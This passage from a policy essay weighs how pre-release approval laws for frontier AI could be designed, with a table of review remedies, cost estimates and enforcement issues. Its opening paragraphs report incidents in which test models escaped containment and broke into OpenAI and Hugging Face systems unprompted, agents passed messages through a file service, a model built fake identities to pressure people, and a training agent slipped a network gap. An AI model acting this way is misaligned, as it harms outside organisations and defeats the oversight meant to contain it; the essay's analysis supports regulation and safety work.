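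An unreleased model can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards reduced to reveal their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have been separate left messages for one another in an internal file service and reached the internet through the same service.

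Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law on releases would not have covered it. The break-in also happened during the kind of test that an approval law would require. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but a test of a model's full hacking ability has to run without some of them. More mandatory testing, at more companies and outside laboratories, would create more chances for such an escape unless the law also set rules for containment.

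Other incidents followed the same pattern. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the work about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

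Lawmakers could address this by making some duties start before release. They could require developers to notify the regulator when staff begin using a frontier model, run hacking tests without internet access, and report any model that escapes. OpenAI itself argued in September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

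Such duties would be expensive. After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until late August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research and estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that believes its own safeguards are adequate would resent being legally required to do the same.

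### Remedies for the burden

Lawmakers could reduce the burden of review in several ways, each of which would cost something and upset someone.

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the evidence an applicant needs | Developers may prepare for the tests instead of reducing the danger | Officials who want to judge each case freely |
| Limit the applications each developer may have pending | Some harmless models come out later | Developers with many models |
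| Charge fees to pay for reviewers | The regulator comes to depend on the industry for money | Small developers, if everyone pays the same |
| Sort models into tiers by risk | Someone has to keep the tests up to date | People worried about dangers that no test measures |
| Set deadlines, and say what happens when one passes | A late review leads to either an untested release or a stalled one | Developers or safety groups, depending on the default |
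| Act against companies that do not apply | Inspections of cloud companies and a larger enforcement staff | Open-weight developers and free-speech advocates |

The case for publishing the requirements has support from both libertarians and liberals. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes approval of AI models but thinks the White House's informal system may be worse, because nobody outside it knows what made Anthropic's Fable too dangerous to release or what later made it safe enough (Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal group, wants the government to disclose any restriction on a model and let developers challenge it in court. Europe provides some evidence that clarity helps. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delayed launches, which GovAI attributes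 to tougher enforcement and slower guidance.

Published tests become less reliable, however, once models may have trained on them. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. The company had to build a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A regulator would have to update its tests this way every few months and keep the questions secret, while still telling developers what kind of evidence it wanted.

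Tiered review would save the most work. If the 28 main models a year each got a six-month review, the other 20 a one-month review and every update a one-week review, the regulator would need about 21 teams, compared with 154 if everything got the full review. A dangerous model could end up in the wrong tier, but the regulator could estimate how often that happens by giving full reviews to a few lower-tier models chosen at random.

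A filing limit would add little to tiered review, because AI developers have less reason than vape companies to flood the agency with applications. It would still be an easy precaution to add. Each developer could have, say, up to three full applications pending at once, and one application could cover a family of closely related models.

The cost of review is manageable. Fatima Faisal Khan's figure for a testing agency is roughly $100 million a year. Divided among 48 new models, that is about $2 million each, or around 2 percent of the $100 million or more that a frontier model cost to train even in 2024. Fees in proportion to a company's AI revenue would keep the cost low for small developers. Finding reviewers would be harder than paying them, as it was for the FDA. AI companies compete for the same experts, so the agency would have to offer unusually high salaries.

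A review deadline has little force unless the law says what happens when the agency misses it, as companies waiting for the FDA have found. OpenAI wants developers to be free to release a model when the agency is late. That is sensible for a model in a low tier, where delay would probably harm the public more than release without review. For a model in the top tier, the developer should have to wait. The agency should get one short extension, after which the developer could ask a court to order a decision. Developers would dislike this, and they would have a fair complaint if the agency was late because Congress had not funded it.

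None of this helps if companies can ignore the process, as many vape makers did. The EU has already had a mild version of this problem with its AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train each general-purpose model. When enforcement began in August 2026, the research group AIAL had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 were missing, not counting models with a later deadline (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). This preliminary count suggests that about a third of the models that needed a summary lacked one, even though writing a summary is much easier than passing a review.

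In the United States, the leading developers are too visible to sell an unapproved model openly. Enforcement would mostly concern foreign and open-weight models, and in practice regulators would target the cloud companies that host them and the businesses that build products on them. Opponents would probably sue. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment, and a ban on hosting published model weights would raise the same objection. The ban would be easier to defend in court if it covered only models that had failed a published test for a specific danger, such as hacking. This limit would also leave most open-weight models alone, so the regulator would need far fewer inspectors than if it had to police every unsubmitted model.
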